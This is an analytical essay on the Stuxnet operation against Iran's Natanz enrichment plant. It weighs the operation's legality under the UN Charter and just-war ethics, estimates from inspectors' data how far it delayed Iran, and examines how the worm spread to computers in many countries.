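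Iraq is an uncomfortable comparison for defenders of Stuxnet. The Bush administration invaded over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, and about three years later its officials proposed the operation against Natanz. Their evidence on Iran was better, since inspectors had seen the centrifuges. But they still had to guess what Iran meant to do with them, and the case for a preventive attack depends on that guess.

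Israel has never joined the NPT and almost certainly has nuclear weapons. If fear of a rival's bomb were enough to justify a preventive attack, Iran could have claimed the same right to sabotage Israel's reactor at Dimona. To avoid this result, a defender of Stuxnet has to rely on something specific to Iran, most plausibly its defiance of the Security Council. But the Council had already chosen sanctions as its response to that defiance.

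### Lucas's verdict and the premise his critics reject

Lucas judges Stuxnet by comparing it with three other cyber operations. He finds that the 2007 attack on Estonia fails every test, because it had no just cause, was not a last resort and hit civilians indiscriminately. He accepts Russia's cyberattacks during its 2008 war with Georgia and Israel's cyberattack that disabled Syria's air defences before the al-Kibar raid, because both hit military targets after negotiations had failed. He admires Stuxnet's precision.

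Lucas draws four conditions for a permissible cyberattack from these cases. The attack must aim primarily or exclusively at military infrastructure. It must reduce an adversary's ability to carry out highly destructive operations, which supplies the just cause. It must neither target nor ultimately harm civilians or civilian infrastructure, and it must be a last resort. Lucas clearly thinks Stuxnet qualifies. But the conditions give it little independent support, because Stuxnet is one of the cases he drew them from, and someone who began by thinking the attack was wrong would have drawn stricter ones.

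Lucas also assumes that the centrifuges belonged to an illegal weapons programme. Grady Morton, a US Air Force reserve lawyer, states the same assumption explicitly in *Cyberspace Operations, Stuxnet, Jus ad Bellum and Jus in Bello* (2013), which finds that the centrifuges were valid military targets, "assuming" that they were enriching uranium for weapons. If they were making reactor fuel, they were civilian machinery, and the precision of the payload did not make them a valid target.

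Roscini would reject Lucas's conclusion even if Iran had been building a bomb, because he holds that neither acquiring nor manufacturing nuclear weapons is an attack, so neither gives another state a right to use force in self-defence. A captured Iranian order to build a warhead would resolve the doubt that Morton expresses with "assuming", but it would not change Roscini's view, because he requires an attack that is under way or about to begin.

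Lucas makes a moral argument and Roscini a legal one, so an attack could in principle be both just and illegal. But the legal rule also has a moral basis, because governments often misjudge their rivals' intentions. A rule that let each government act on its own suspicions would permit many attacks on states that were no threat. Anyone who wants an exception for Iran needs to explain why the suspicion about Iran deserved more trust than the one about Iraq.

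### "Use of force" and "armed attack"

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or "use of force" against another state's territory or political independence. The Charter allows only two exceptions. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council can authorize force. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, ruling on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, treated armed attacks as the gravest uses of force and distinguished them from lesser uses by their scale and effects. On that reading, a state can suffer an illegal use of force and still have no right to respond with force.

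The best-known attempt to apply these rules to cyber operations is the *Tallinn Manual*, which some twenty specialists wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. *International Law in Cyberspace* (Schmitt, 2012), by the manual's general editor, describes the method. The experts took part in a personal capacity, adopted the rules unanimously and intended them to reflect customary international law. NATO and the International Committee of the Red Cross sent non-voting observers. "States make law, not scholars," Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013), and the manual is not legally binding.

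The experts all agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, since it destroyed physical objects. They disagreed about whether its effects were severe enough to make it an armed attack as well. Roscini thinks they arguably were not.

Morton thinks a state that suffers illegal force should always have the right to defend itself, and he argues that any other rule would be absurd. He reports that a US government lawyer described this view as the official American position. His definition of force requires a physical intrusion into the target's computer infrastructure and an intention to cause physical damage, injury or death, but it does not require actual damage. He compares a failed worm to a cruise missile that an Iranian ship fires at the Empire State Building but that lands harmlessly in the water.

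The missile example shows that a failed attack can still be a use of force, but the rest of Morton's argument is weaker. A state that suffers a small use of force can still protest, impose sanctions or go to the Security Council, and the gap between a use of force and an armed attack keeps minor incidents from turning into wars. Morton's position is also awkward for Stuxnet's probable creators. If every illegal use of force is an armed attack, then Stuxnet was one, and Iran had a right to defend itself by force against the United States. Self-defence must still be necessary and proportionate, so that right would not have covered a revenge attack years after the worm had stopped working.

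James Lewis, the Washington analyst who defended the operation, told The Washington Times that a cyberattack is generally not an act of force and that the experts behind the manual were writing "way ahead of practice". He cited NATO's refusal to treat the cyberattack on Estonia as an attack on an ally. Governments had said little about where the threshold for force lay, but the Estonian attack blocked websites, while Stuxnet broke machinery. Agents who broke the same machinery with hammers would have been using force, and it is hard to see why doing it with code should be different.

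The classification matters because it rules out most of the legal excuses. Roscini considers three of them. Self-defence fails because Iran had not attacked and was not about to. The traditional standard for using force before an attack comes from the *Caroline* affair, a dispute over a British raid on an American steamer in 1837, and requires a necessity that leaves "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Stuxnet took years to prepare. Security Council authorization fails because no resolution on Iran permitted force, as several Council members said when they voted.

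The remaining excuse is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits to make another state stop its own wrongdoing. Only an injured state may take one, and Roscini argues that neither of the suspected attackers was injured in the required sense, because Iran owed compliance with the Council's demands to all UN members and its defiance did not specially affect any of them. A state must also normally call on the wrongdoer to stop and give notice of its response, which is hardly possible in a secret operation. The argument about injury is technical, and Israel would surely say that Iran's enrichment affected it more than most. But even an injured state may not use force as a countermeasure. An operation that only copied files might escape this rule, but it would not have slowed the centrifuges. Stuxnet had to break equipment to serve as an alternative to bombing, so it could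 not be excused as a countermeasure.

### Looser rules for force short of war

Some ethicists think the ordinary rules are too strict for small attacks because they were designed for wars. Walzer proposed calling the rules for measures short of war *jus ad vim* (the right to use force), by analogy with *jus ad bellum* (the right to go to war). War has unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences, so a limited strike, which usually has fewer, may need a less weighty cause. Walzer also thinks lesser measures are obviously preferable to war if they promise to work nearly as well.

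Al Lewis (2020), in *Just Short of Cyberwar*, applies the idea to cyberattacks, with Stuxnet as one of two case studies. His framework has five parts: intentional harm by cyber means, preventive force, deterrence by punishing a series of attacks instead of each one, sovereignty over networks, and the reaction of other states. In his account, preventive force includes a moral obligation to act before a conflict escalates. The fact that Stuxnet was preventive, the weakest part of the case for it, would then count in its favour, provided that Iran's programme was leading to a larger conflict.

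The philosopher Helen Frowe replies that this approach puts too much weight on whether something counts as war. The existing principle of proportionality already accounts for scale, since a smaller harm needs a smaller good to justify it. The proposal therefore adds something only if it also relaxes the requirement of a just cause. It also doesn't favour code in particular. Its supporters have mostly discussed drones and other limited strikes, and the raid on Osirak was over in minutes. Looser rules that permitted Stuxnet might well have permitted an air raid on Natanz too.

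Critics also fear that looser rules would make force routine. Cook can imagine a government being tempted to use some cyber weapons too often and too broadly, for example because code can knock out a power grid without a kinetic attack. He also suggests that citizens will see less of what their government does with code than with other weapons, though he calls this a difference of degree. A reporter can photograph the fragments of a secret bomb but could hardly follow a secret operation through computer networks. The damage from small attacks also accumulates. A state that breaks a few hundred of its rival's centrifuges every year may stay within the limits each time, but after ten years it will have destroyed an industry it would not have been allowed to bomb. Al Lewis counts cumulative effects when he discusses how to punish attackers, and anyone who adopts his framework should count them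 against preventive sabotage as well.

International law may eventually develop looser rules. The legal scholar David Fidler took the muted reaction to Stuxnet as a sign that governments did not regard it as force. Roscini disagrees. No state had admitted the attack or offered a legal justification for others to accept, and Iran's foreign minister denounced such attacks at the UN in 2012 as "nuclear terrorism". Other governments' silence is also poor evidence of consent, because they may have kept quiet out of gladness that Iran's nuclear programme had been delayed, or because they wanted to do something similar.

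### Whether sabotage comes before or after the last resort

If sabotage is force, a state must first try every peaceful course with a reasonable chance of success. If it is a lesser measure, closer to sanctions, a state considering air strikes must try sabotage first. Both requirements can hold, because the principle of last resort requires a state to try less harmful options before more harmful ones. Sabotage that breaks machines should therefore come after talks, inspections and sanctions, but before bombing.

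How early a state may turn to sabotage depends on the kind of sabotage. Pope (2019), in *A Better State of War*, welcomes the prospect that code could achieve effects that once required killing, and cites the Israeli operation against Syrian air defences, in which the attackers apparently switched the radar off and left it intact. A measure like that could come fairly early. Stuxnet destroyed equipment and deceived the people running it, so it ranks close to an air strike that kills nobody.

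Stuxnet was not clearly a last resort by this standard. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006 and added to them in March 2007, March 2008 and June 2010. An early version of the worm was circulating by November 2007, so the attackers did not wait to find out whether sanctions would work. Lucas himself warns that states may treat code as "the first and preferable resort", although he is writing about cyber conflict in general, not Stuxnet.

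A defender can answer that last resort does not require trying every other option in turn. If sanctions were working too slowly, each month of waiting gave Iran more enriched uranium, and the attackers could reasonably use sabotage alongside sanctions. In November 2013 Iran and six powers signed an interim agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The agreement weakens any claim that diplomacy was hopeless, but it came after years of sanctions and sabotage, so it does not show that talks alone would have succeeded in 2007. Roscini adds that the operation may have hampered the negotiations under way when analysts found the worm.

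### If premise 1 fails

Premise 1 is unproven for Natanz on the public evidence. Iran's defiance justified pressure, but the attackers could not establish the intention that would justify destroying its property, and they had not exhausted the alternatives. Secret intelligence could change this judgement, and anyone who thinks a small chance of nuclear war outweighs almost everything else will accept a lower standard of proof.

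If a preventive attack was not permissible, Stuxnet was wrong even if it was much less harmful than an air raid. Comparing the weapons is still useful, because a government that is determined to attack should choose the less harmful one, and its officials, allies and critics have good reason to press it to do so. Logicians discuss a similar case in which a man is going to commit murder. If he does it, he ought to do it gently, but it does not follow that he ought to murder anyone gently. Likewise, a government that chose the less harmful weapon could have chosen not to attack, and it still owes its victim an apology and compensation.

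A government cannot justify an act by saying that it would otherwise have done something worse. Even if Israel would otherwise have bombed Natanz, that does not excuse Israel for sabotaging it, because Israel could have chosen to do neither. The United States had a better argument if it joined the operation to forestall an Israeli raid that it could not otherwise prevent. It would then have been limiting another state's wrong, though by harming Iran without Iran's consent. The strength of that argument depends on how hard Washington had tried to persuade Israel not to attack.

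## What the sabotage achieved at Natanz

Premise 2 is that code can delay a dangerous project about as well as bombs can. Whether this is true matters morally because the less an attack can be expected to achieve, the less harm it can justify. If an act of sabotage carried a 2 per cent risk of starting a war, a government might defend that risk to delay a rival's nuclear bomb by ten years, but hardly to delay it by ten weeks. If the sabotage achieves nothing, it has no benefit that could justify even the hours strangers spend removing the code from their computers.

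### The inspectors' counts

The public evidence about losses at Natanz comes mostly from International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, who reported every few months on how many cascades Iran had installed and how many were enriching. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) compiled these counts in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* for the Institute for Science and International Security. The plant had three modules, A24, A26 and A28, each with room for 18 cascades of 164 centrifuges. A28 had machines but was not yet enriching. In the table, "spinning empty" means a cascade was under vacuum with no uranium going in, and the last column is the number of enriching cascades multiplied by 164.

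| Date | A24: enriching | A26: enriching | A26: spinning empty | A26: out of service | Centrifuges enriching in the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 4,592 |
| 2 November 2009 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 3,936 |
| 31 January 2010 | 17 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 3,772 |
| 24 May 2010 | 18 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3,936 |
| 28 August 2010 | 17 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3,772 |

In June 2009, 12 of A26's cascades were enriching uranium. By November only six were, and over the next three months Iran disconnected centrifuges in 11 cascades. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and infer that these had broken. The 11 cascades held 1,804 centrifuges, so Iran may have disconnected many that still worked.

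Nobody outside Iran counted the broken rotors, so estimates of the damage are indirect. Zetter (2011) describes inspectors who reviewed footage from cameras outside the cascade rooms and were stunned by how many centrifuges workers were replacing. Later estimates put the number at between 1,000 and 2,000 over a few months. The inspectors had no right to ask why, because their job was to track nuclear material. The lower figure has become standard, and *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, gives nearly 1,000 centrifuges out of 9,000.

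The plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed at its peak in November 2009, so a loss of 1,000 is about 11.5 per cent of them. Glaser (2017), in *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*, calls 980 machines one-fifth of the total, which is roughly right if the total includes only the 4,920 that were enriching uranium in June 2009.

Officials close to the agency told Albright and colleagues that up to 10 per cent of the IR-1 centrifuges could fail in a normal year, or about 870 at the plant's peak size. Over a full year, a loss of 1,000 machines, or 11.5 per cent, would be only slightly worse than usual. But if most of them failed in the three months between the November and January counts, when ordinary breakage would have been at most about 220, the rate was more than four times the normal maximum. The Institute for Science and International Security later concluded that the valve attack was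 apparently active by late 2007, while Iran was still setting up its first module, so the worm may also have caused some of the breakage that officials considered normal.

### Output rose while machines failed

Natanz maintained its production of low-enriched uranium even as the number of working centrifuges fell. Albright and colleagues found that production increased significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when the losses were worst, and then held steady for many months. Glaser puts the increase at 80 to 120 kilograms a month. He also writes that the number of operating centrifuges rose during the attack, but the inspectors' counts from August 2009 to August 2010 show a fall.

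The trouble mostly affected cascades that were not enriching uranium. Twelve of A26's cascades were already spinning empty in November, and the six that were enriching kept going. Albright and colleagues suggest that Iran may have replaced broken machines in its enriching cascades first. They also point out that output stayed far below the IR-1's design level, and that after February 2010 Iran had to feed in more uranium to get the same amount of product.

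So the fair comparison is with what Iran would have produced without the worm. Iran was producing 120 kilograms a month from about 24 cascades, or roughly 5 kilograms per cascade. If the six cascades that stopped enriching between June and November 2009 had kept going at that rate, Iran would have had roughly another 30 kilograms a month. Over a year that is 360 kilograms, or three months' output at the actual rate. If all 12 of the idle cascades in A26 had been enriching, the loss over a year would be six months' output. Both figures assume that the worm kept those cascades idle, but they leave out any loss from A28, which was still not enriching in August 2010, perhaps because the operators were busy with A26.

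Iran briefly stopped enriching uranium in November 2010, and Albright, Stricker and Walrond thought production might have dropped (*IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, 2010). Any drop was temporary, and three months later a Western diplomat who had seen the IAEA's confidential reports said the Iranians had "been able to quickly replace broken machines", according to a press report quoted in Hot Air's *Stuxnet did minimal damage to Iran's key nuclear facility* (2011). Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) quotes a draft in which the Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the worm had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. By Glaser's figures, Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

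### Whether the worm caused the losses

Van Dine (2017), in *After Stuxnet*, treats it as established that the worm caused the unusual breakage of late 2009 and 2010. The Langner Group is more careful, noting that nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected at Natanz, so the problems inspectors recorded in 2009 could in theory have had a completely different cause.

Albright and colleagues consider several explanations other than Stuxnet for the centrifuge failures in A26. Iran may have filled A26 with badly made centrifuges, perhaps the first it built from its own parts. This is possible, they write, but would not explain why the machines took so long to fail. Another possibility is a different act of sabotage, since a foreign intelligence service had reportedly tampered with power units that Iran bought in Turkey. They also could not confirm that Natanz used the motor drives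 that Stuxnet targeted, and the inspectors did not know which drives were there. A24 ran almost normally throughout, which could mean that the worm never reached it or that Iran replaced its broken machines quickly.

The speed-changing version of Stuxnet dates from June 2009, and A26 began to deteriorate that summer, which suggests that the worm was a cause. In November 2010, Iran's atomic energy chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said Westerners had sent the virus "one year and several months ago", which is consistent with that timing. He also claimed that Iran had caught it before it did any harm, but he had a strong motive to deny any damage. Stuxnet probably caused a large part of the excess breakage, though the evidence does not support a precise share.

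### Estimates of the delay

The first estimates of the delay were much longer than the later ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* reports a claim by the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab that the worm may have set Iran back five years or more. In 2012 Sanger reported that the Obama administration internally estimated the delay at 18 months to two years, and that some experts inside the government doubted those estimates.

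Two scholars who worked from the inspectors' data found a much smaller effect. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Lindsay, a political scientist and former US Navy officer, argues that cyber weapons add only marginally to the power of states that are already strong. In a passage that Glaser quotes, he finds at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London goes further in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013). She calls the evidence of any impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and suggests that Iran may have benefited overall.

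| Source of the estimate | Estimated effect | On what |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky Lab, in Infosecurity Magazine | Five years or more | Progress towards a weapon |
| Early estimates, in Glaser | Three to five years | The nuclear programme |
| Obama administration, in Sanger | 18 months to two years | The nuclear programme |
| Later assessments, in Glaser | Months | The nuclear programme |
| Lindsay | A temporary slowdown at best | The rate of enrichment |
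| Barzashka | No setback, and possibly a net gain for Iran | Enrichment and the time to a bomb |

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. A worm can delay a plant's expansion by a year while the stockpile keeps growing, and a government would use the stockpile to make a bomb. The administration's estimate may also rest on secret intelligence, but the officials behind it had reason to present the operation as a success. Lindsay's data are public, but he relied on the same inspection reports and institute's analyses as nearly everyone else, so his agreement with them doesn't independently confirm their conclusions.

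The first of Barzashka's two arguments is that Stuxnet did not set back Iran's nuclear program. In *Stuxnet virus may have actually helped the Iranian nuclear program*, Hopkins quotes her finding that the number of operating centrifuges fell by more than 300 between May and August 2009 while Iran installed almost twice as many new ones. She concludes from this that the worm did not hinder Iran's ability to install and operate machines. But those months came before the worst losses, and a year later the newest module was still not enriching. She concedes that production might have grown faster without the worm, and a defender of Stuxnet would claim exactly that effect.

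The second part of her argument is that the attack helped Iran. It revealed weaknesses that Iran might not have found, made Iran guard its plants more carefully, and led other governments to believe the programme had suffered a major setback while it was advancing. She also thinks the attackers used their weapon too early. Even a short interruption could have given other states time to respond if Iran had been racing to produce weapons-grade uranium, but Iran was not doing that in 2009.

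Her best point is about timing. The claim of a net benefit is weaker because it relies partly on improvements made during the attack, without showing that the attack caused them. For example, Iran began enriching to nearly 20 per cent in February 2010, after talks on foreign fuel for a research reactor in Tehran had stalled. Glaser similarly infers from the rising output that the attack spurred Iran on. But Iran had been expanding the plant for years and would probably have continued without the attack.

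Stuxnet most plausibly delayed Iran by some months, which is not far short of what the 2025 bombing achieved if the measure is the time Iran would need to make a single bomb. But an air raid in late 2009 that reached the underground halls could have destroyed most of the 8,692 centrifuges, which Iran had taken about three years to install. Premise 2 therefore holds for Stuxnet only if the attacker wanted a short delay, or if Iran would have rebuilt quickly or in secret after being bombed.

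### Whether Stuxnet averted an Israeli strike

A few months' delay would be a large benefit if it kept Israel from bombing Natanz. Aanonsen traces how scholars came to describe Stuxnet as a substitute for force that eased tension between the two sides, and notes that this reading assumes a strike was a real alternative. To test this reading, historians would need to establish whether Israel's leaders were ready and able to attack, and whether they held back because of the sabotage.

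The most direct public evidence that sabotage helped delay an Israeli strike is a January 2009 report by Sanger. He wrote that Israel had asked Bush in 2008 for bunker-busting bombs to use on Natanz, and that Bush put the Israelis off and told them about new covert action against Iran's programme. So Washington offered Israel sabotage as a reason to wait. But Bush also withheld the bombs, and that alone might have been enough to prevent a strike.

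Later evidence suggests that Stuxnet was not what kept Israel from striking Iran. Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister at the time, said in recordings broadcast in 2015 that he and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had wanted to strike in 2010, 2011 and 2012. He blamed a military chief who said the forces were not ready, ministers who changed their minds, and a scheduling clash with a joint US-Israeli exercise, and he did not credit Stuxnet. If the worm did cause a delay, it may have lasted only a year or two.

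The use of a cyberattack in place of a military strike is better documented in a case from 2019. Aanonsen describes how President Donald Trump rejected a military strike on Iran and American forces attacked its missile-control computers on the same day. The record shows that a strike was under consideration in that case, and no comparable record has come out for Natanz.

Israel's decision whether to strike would have depended on how much its leaders believed Stuxnet had delayed Iran's program, which could differ from the actual delay. Even if the worm achieved little, it might have averted a strike if they thought it was working. Barzashka complains that the world overestimated the damage. That overestimate let Iran progress quietly, but it may also have kept Israel from attacking.

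Some writers add that Stuxnet helped bring Iran to the talks that produced the 2015 nuclear deal. Glaser replies that Iran had offered inspections in 2003, when it had only 164 centrifuges running, and had agreed to ship uranium abroad in 2010, before anyone had identified the worm. It is therefore doubtful that Iran negotiated only because of the sabotage, although the sabotage may have influenced the terms.

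Stuxnet did not end the danger of a strike on Natanz, as a blackout at the plant in 2021 and its bombing in 2025 show. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* reports that David Albright suspected the blackout had wrecked centrifuges. But the bombing is weak evidence about whether a strike was likely in 2009. By 2025 the United States had abandoned the nuclear deal, Iran was enriching to 60 per cent, and Israel had badly weakened Iran's allies in Lebanon. A government that attacked under those conditions might not have attacked in 2009, even without Stuxnet.

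### What the attackers could have expected

The people who approved Stuxnet can be judged only by what they had reason to expect, just as a town council is right to evacuate people before a forecast flood even if the river stays within its banks. But whether cyber sabotage works as well as bombing depends on what happened.

The attackers had good reason to expect broken centrifuges, since by Sanger's account they had tested the worm on real ones, but they had less reason to expect a long delay. In mid-2008 an official from a government that closely tracked the programme told the Institute for Science and International Security that Iran was running its centrifuges below their nominal speed so that fewer would break. If that government knew how Iran coped with breakage, the attackers probably did too. Still, even an expert could overestimate the damage. At the end of 2010 Langner expected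 the next inspection to reveal far more than 984 damaged machines, but diplomats soon said the plant had recovered.

Albright and colleagues conclude that Stuxnet failed if it was meant to destroy all the centrifuges, but may have succeeded, at least for a time, if it was meant to destroy a limited number without being noticed. Anyone who defends the sabotage as a success because it had the more limited aim must, to be consistent, also judge its proportionality by that aim, weighing its risks against the value of breaking some centrifuges rather than the value of preventing an Iranian bomb.

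On 18 February 2010, the inspectors reported that 11 cascades in A26 had disconnected centrifuges, and their data showed output rising over the same months. The attackers compiled new versions of the worm on 1 March and 14 April. They might have taken the disconnected cascades as a sign of success, but by then they had evidence that Iran could lose centrifuges and still produce more uranium. They should have expected less delay from the later versions than they could reasonably have hoped for in 2008.

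The Langner Group suspects that by then delay was no longer the attackers' only aim. It speculates that between 2008 and 2009 they realized they were running the first field experiment with a new kind of weapon, and cared less about being caught. It bases this guess on how much less stealthy the later versions were. If it is right, the attackers also expected to learn about their own weapon. That knowledge may have been valuable to them, but it cannot help justify an attack whose only just cause was the danger of an Iranian bomb.

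## How the worm spread beyond Natanz, and what control of effects requires

Premise 3 is that code harms fewer people than bombs because the attacker can confine its effects to the target. This is only partly true of Stuxnet. As far as anyone knows, its payload wrecked only the centrifuges at Natanz, but its spreading code copied the worm to computers in more than 155 countries, and nearly all of those computers had nothing to do with enriching uranium.

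### How far the worm travelled

The infection figures come from data the worm sent to a control server run by its makers. For each infected computer with an internet connection, the data included the computer's name, its addresses and whether it had the Siemens software for programming controllers. Symantec began monitoring this traffic on 20 July 2010. By 29 September it had counted roughly 100,000 infected machines, about 60 per cent of them in Iran, which leaves some 40,000 in other countries.

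The true total was higher, because the count left out computers without an internet connection, which were the ones the attackers most needed to reach. New infections in Iran also stopped appearing in the figures on 22 August, probably because Iran had blocked connections to the control servers. But these gaps are unlikely to account for anything close to the ten million machines that Rowe assumes.

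The worm also logged the name of each computer it infected and the time of infection. It carried this log to the next computer, so a single sample shows the path it took. From 3,280 samples, Symantec reconstructed about 12,000 infections and traced them all to ten first infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Infosecurity Magazine's *Stuxnet Was First Aimed at Five Iranian Industrial Firms*, citing research by Kaspersky Lab, names them as Foolad Technic Engineering, Behpajooh, Neda Industrial Group, Control-Gostar Jahed and Kala Electric. Kaspersky's researchers believed the last was Kalaye Electric, which TechCentral.ie describes as the main manufacturer of the IR-1. The attackers evidently targeted firms whose staff or files might end up inside the plant.

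Much of the spread began at Behpajooh, an automation company in Isfahan. According to Threatpost's *Stuxnet’s First Five Victims Provided Path to Natanz*, all three later versions of the worm hit the company, and Kaspersky's researchers call it "Patient Zero". They think the worm then got into a large industrial complex linked to dozens of other businesses, and reached thousands of systems within two or three months.

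Symantec's figures suggest that the attackers could predict little about how far the worm would spread, because this depended heavily on which computers it infected first. The March 2010 version entered at a single organisation and accounts for 69 per cent of the 12,000 infections, or about 8,300. The April 2010 version was almost identical and entered at three organisations, including the same one, but spread much less. Symantec suggests that the March infection may have begun in a department with weaker security, though it warns that the samples may be unrepresentative.

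### The limits built into the code

Stuxnet's authors did try to restrict it. Symantec and The Langner Group describe four main limits.

| Limit | What it restricted | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Target check | The payload acted only on controllers that matched the expected equipment and its behaviour | Copying to computers that had nothing to do with centrifuges |
| Cap on memory sticks | The worm deleted itself from a stick once the stick had infected three computers | Copying over networks, and the number of sticks |
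| No random targets | The worm tried only computers on the same network or those that shared its files or memory sticks | Company networks that extend across borders |
| End date of 24 June 2012 | New infections after that day | Two years of spread after discovery, and code already on controllers |

The target check was the strictest of these. It first looked for matching motor drives. The later payload then acted only after the drives had reported frequencies between 807 and 1,210 hertz for nearly two weeks. Ordinary factory motors run at frequencies far below that range, so the payload would not have acted at a water company that used the same drives.

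The cap on memory sticks was much weaker, as some simple mathematics in Rowe's paper helps to explain. Let *R* be the average number of further computers that each infected computer infects. If *R* is below 1, one first infection leads on average to

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

infections in all. An *R* of 0.5 gives 2 infections, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.99 gives 100. If *R* is 1 or more, the worm keeps spreading until it runs out of computers or their owners stop it. Ten first infections of Stuxnet led to at least 12,000, so *R* was either a hair below 1 or above it, and Rowe thinks it was above. Three computers per stick could not keep *R* below 1, since each of those computers could infect another stick. The cap slowed the worm and made it less conspicuous, but it did not contain it.

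The end date shows that the attackers did not want the worm to spread forever, but it only stopped the worm from installing itself on more computers. The Langner Group found nothing in the code that could switch off a payload already on a controller. To stop the sabotage, someone would have had to get Iran's engineers to reload clean programs.

Rowe argues that an ethical attacker would have made the worm remove itself from computers it had only passed through. The attackers could have done some of this, because Symantec lists an uninstall routine among the worm's functions and the control servers could send new code to any machine that contacted them. For about a month after VirusBlokAda reported the worm, the attackers could perhaps have used the servers to remove it from those machines. By early 2011, Symantec had detected no further code from the servers, and the attackers had lost control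 of the servers.

Stuxnet did not have to spread so widely. McDonald and colleagues found that the earliest known version travelled only inside project files for the Siemens software, so it could not infect a computer without that software. Another sabotage program, fast16, which corrupts calculations, kept to local networks. The Langner Group infers that the attackers added Stuxnet's more aggressive spreading code after they could no longer place the worm directly on the computers of people with access to the plant. If so, the worm spread to outsiders' computers because the attackers had lost that access.

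### Whether the worm escaped by accident

Sanger's sources described the spread as an accident. According to the article that D'Ascanio reprints, an error in a new version of the worm allowed it to infect an engineer's computer when he connected it to the centrifuges at Natanz in 2010. He then left the plant and went online, and the worm did not detect that its environment had changed. One official told Obama that the Israelis had probably modified the code, and Vice President Joe Biden said they had gone "too far". Sanger says it is unclear who introduced the error. Time's *Obama, Israel Behind Stuxnet Worm and Accelerated Iran Cyberattacks* mentions only the allegation against Israeli engineers.

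In an interview for WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger said he and his colleagues had at first assumed that intelligence officials released the worm outside Natanz, hoping it would get in. They changed their minds after talking to participants.

The Langner Group says this story cannot be true. An infected controller holds only the payload, not the code that copies the worm between computers, so an engineer could not have caught the worm from the centrifuges' controllers. The spreading code also never picked internet addresses at random, which it would have had to do if it treated the whole internet as the plant's network. According to Langner, contractors carried the worm to their other clients, whose own contractors carried it further. The worm could also spread between a company's distant offices if they were connected by private links over the internet,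 because it treated them as part of the local network.

Symantec's logs strongly support Langner's account. They show the worm at outside firms in June and July 2009, a year before the supposed escape, and Symantec traced every infection it reconstructed back to one of those firms. A separate leak from Natanz remains possible, because the samples cover only a fraction of the infections, but it isn't needed to explain the spread.

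Sanger's sources may still have been describing something real. The version that spread most dates from March 2010, a few months before the meeting with Obama. It was the first to exploit a flaw that let the worm infect a computer as soon as someone viewed the contents of a memory stick. Officials who had expected it to behave like its predecessor could have called the result an error. They also had a motive to call it that, because deciding to infect strangers' computers would have looked worse.

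### Accident, recklessness and accepted harm

The attackers are less to blame if the spread was an accident. Suppose three drivers each injure a pedestrian. The first had her brakes serviced, but they failed anyway. She was unlucky, although she may owe compensation. The second knew his brakes were worn but didn't bother to fix them, which was reckless. The third was driving an ambulance and accepted a slightly higher risk of hitting someone in order to save a patient. Whether that was right depends on how large the risk was, how much the patient needed the speed, and whether a safer route was available.

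In Langner's account, Stuxnet's makers were in the position of the ambulance driver. He points out that the worm sent its makers the names and addresses of the computers it infected, which suggests that they expected it to reach outsiders, accepted this and wanted to track its spread. This information would also have shown them who else the contractors worked for, and perhaps where Iran had other nuclear sites. Symantec similarly thinks the attackers may have considered the outside infections necessary.

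Accepting a harm in advance can be more defensible than causing it through recklessness, but only if the attackers estimated the harm and tried to reduce it. Just-war theorists usually allow an attacker to cause foreseen harm to bystanders when it is proportionate and the attacker does not use that harm as a means. Walzer adds that the attacker must try to reduce it, even if that requires some sacrifice. The target check satisfies Walzer's condition for the payload. It is much harder to argue that the spread satisfies it, because the worm went from spreading through project files to copying itself aggressively.

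The condition about means also divides the victims into two groups. Infecting an office in India did nothing for the attackers, so it was a side effect. Infecting Behpajooh was part of the plan, because the attackers meant its staff to carry the worm onward. A defender of the operation can say that a firm that built centrifuges had made itself liable to interference, but a firm that also sold control systems to steel mills is less clearly liable, and its other customers had done nothing to make themselves liable.

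According to Sanger's sources, Obama asked in 2010 whether the code could do damage outside the plant, and he got hedged answers. He then ordered the attacks to continue without a clear estimate. This is the best evidence of recklessness, because a president should have that estimate before he approves an attack, and Obama was still asking for it a year after the worm reached its first outside company. Anyone familiar with the target check could have told him that damage elsewhere was very unlikely, so his briefers either did not know how their own weapon worked or did not trust it.

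On this evidence, the attackers probably foresaw and accepted some spread, and were reckless about how far it would go. The spread did much less harm than it might have because they had been so careful about the payload.

### Estimating the harm to outsiders

A worm can spread indiscriminately without doing indiscriminate damage. The expected harm to outsiders depends on both:

expected outside harm = *N* × (*p* × *h* + *c*)

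Here *N* is the number of outside machines the worm infects, *p* is the chance that the payload fires on any one of them, *h* is the harm if it does, and *c* is the cost of cleaning up one machine. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Design | *N* | *p* | *h* | *c* | Expected outside harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide spread, strict target check | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | $20 | $3 million |
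| Wide spread, loose target check | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $20 | $102 million |
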